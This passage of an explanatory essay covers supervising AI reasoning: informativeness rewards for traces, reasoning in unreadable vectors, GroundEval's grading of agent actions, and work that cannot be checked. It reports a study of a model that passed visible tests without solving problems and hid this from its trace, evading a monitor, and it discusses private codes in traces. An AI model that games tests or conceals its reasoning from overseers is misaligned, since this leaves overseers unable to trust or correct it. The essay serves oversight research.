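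Anwar and colleagues conclude that developers should train traces to be informative. Their method doesn't ask whether a step is good. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output, and the reward for trace i is

log P(output i | trace i) − log (average of P(output i | trace k) over all the traces),

divided by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the trace would reveal nothing about what the model was going to do.

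This reward does not inherently favour Route A over Route B. But it could encourage a private code in which harmless-looking phrases signal particular outputs. To discourage this, the researchers penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on a model that had learned to pass visible programming tests without solving the problem, and to keep this out of its trace. A monitor reading the traces caught 1.4% of these cheats before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed more than three in five cheats. Rewarding longer traces raised the share caught to only 3.9%. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its trace.

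Their results support part of the reply. Training can make traces more useful to a reader, so a general rule against training the trace is probably too strong. But their reward strengthens the link between the trace and the output, whereas a PRM rewards the trace for looking right, so the evidence for their reward doesn't apply to PRMs.

A possible compromise is to grade only the steps of the solution that the model presents to its reader, not the working before it. This would keep process supervision where people most need clear steps. One risk is that a model that learns to present tidy solutions may start tidying its private working as well.

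### Reasoning without words

Some models do part of their reasoning without producing text. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and uses it to choose the next token. A continuous-thought model skips the token and feeds the hidden state back in. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), slightly simplified,

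h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t) and e_(t+1) = g(h_t),

where x is the question, h_t is the hidden state, e_t is a vector that takes the place of a word, and g either leaves the hidden state alone or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these vectors, the model goes back to producing text and gives its answer.

Some models learn to reason in vectors instead of words by training on written reasoning. COCONUT, one of the best-known designs, replaces the written steps with vectors in stages during training. CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors. Looped models, another family, pass the data through the same layers several times before producing each token.

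The appeal is efficiency, since a hidden state can carry much more information than one word. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, says that COCONUT's vectors can hold several lines of reasoning at once. One vector might combine the openings of Route A and Route B.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) concludes from earlier work that reasoning in vectors can match or exceed written reasoning. So far the evidence comes from fairly small models. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) calls tests on models with up to eight billion parameters large-scale, but today's leading systems are far bigger. Reinforcement learning has also brought little benefit to models that reason in vectors, though it has greatly improved those that reason in writing. Current reasoning models still write extensive traces, so this is mostly a future problem.

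If such models become common, all three decisions behind a step grade become hard to make. The designers choose how many vectors there are, so the boundaries between them needn't correspond to stages of an argument. An expert's list of steps would have no written steps to match. Nobody can tell by looking whether a vector is right, because, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) says, continuous thoughts have "no inherent textual interpretation". A vector that combined two routes might not have a single correct label.

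A kind of process supervision is still possible here, though a person can't read the steps to mark them. In principle, rollouts could start from one of the vectors to estimate its value, as they do for a written step. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* rewards the sequence of internal states in looped models and reports better reasoning as a result.

People may be able to recover some of the meaning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* used probes, which are simple tests for whether a particular piece of information is present in a vector. Adjusting the vectors along the directions the probes found improved the model's performance without further training, which suggests that the probes had detected something the model uses. The chess study also extracted AlphaZero's ideas from a network's internal numbers, but it needed heavy filtering and world-class experts, and still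 produced no written description of any idea. A probe also detects only what its designer chose to test for. One that tests for "5x = 6x − 14" could miss Route B, just as a line-matching grader does.

### Checking what an agent did

When an agent works with documents and tools, evaluators can grade its actions instead of its reasoning. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents on what they searched, opened and cited, and on whether they were allowed to see that material. Ordinary software computes the scores, so the same record of actions always gets the same score.

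GroundEval asks three kinds of question and gives different weights to the answer and to the evidence behind it.

| Kind of question | What the agent must do | Weight of answer | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Use only what a given person could have known at a given time | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual | Identify a real cause and effect in the records | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Silence | Look in the right places before saying that something doesn't exist | 0.30 | 0.70 |

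For example, the question may be whether anyone wrote a report on a particular incident. If nobody did, an agent that says "no" without searching gets full marks for the answer but none for the evidence, a total of 0.3. In a perspective question, the agent might have to decide whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. If the agent relies on a report from 12 March, it fails on evidence even if its answer is correct.

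These checks can catch errors that a persuasive answer hides. In one of Flynt's case studies, two leading language models acting as judges gave an agent's response scores of at least 0.85. The agent had never opened the document its answer depended on, and GroundEval gave the response zero.

GroundEval's rules for each task specify what the agent must check and which evidence is off limits, but not the order in which it must act. An agent could satisfy them by an unfamiliar route, with an unfaithful trace, or with no trace at all. But GroundEval drafts the rules from a recorded run, and a person corrects them. If that run searched two databases and the reviewer keeps both searches as requirements, an agent that settles the matter by searching only one will lose marks.

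Actions can mislead in the same way as words. An agent might open the right document and then ignore it, or cite it to support a conclusion it had already reached. Evaluators could test for this by changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes, much as researchers do with hints.

### Work that nobody can check

None of these methods helps much with open-ended work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Flynt deliberately leaves style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality out of GroundEval. Suppose a model writes a plan for a city to adapt to an ageing population. Software can confirm that the sources exist, the sums are right and the model consulted the latest census. The plan could pass all these checks and still be bad, and the city may not find out for 20 years.

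Experts can read the plan, but their judgment is least reliable where the model's thinking is most unusual. The grandmasters who noticed AlphaZero's move and chose another were wrong by the standard of a much stronger player, but city planning has no such player to check the experts against. If an expert rejects an unfamiliar proposal, it gets the same low mark in training whether it is brilliant or foolish. If the expert approves it, the model may have learned only to sound convincing.

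Graders can avoid some of the damage by separating "this is wrong" from "I can't tell". OpenAI told PRM800K labellers to give a negative mark to steps that were too hard to check. For an open-ended plan, leaving such steps unmarked would make more sense, so that training doesn't push the model away from them. But a model could then avoid negative marks by writing obscure steps.

The chess study also suggests a way to test an unfamiliar idea without approving it in advance. Planners could study the model's reasoning about some cities, then use what they learned to predict what happened in others, where the results are known. If their predictions improved more than those of planners who had studied an ordinary textbook, the idea would deserve more trust. The test would need cities whose histories the model hadn't seen in training, and those may be hard to find.
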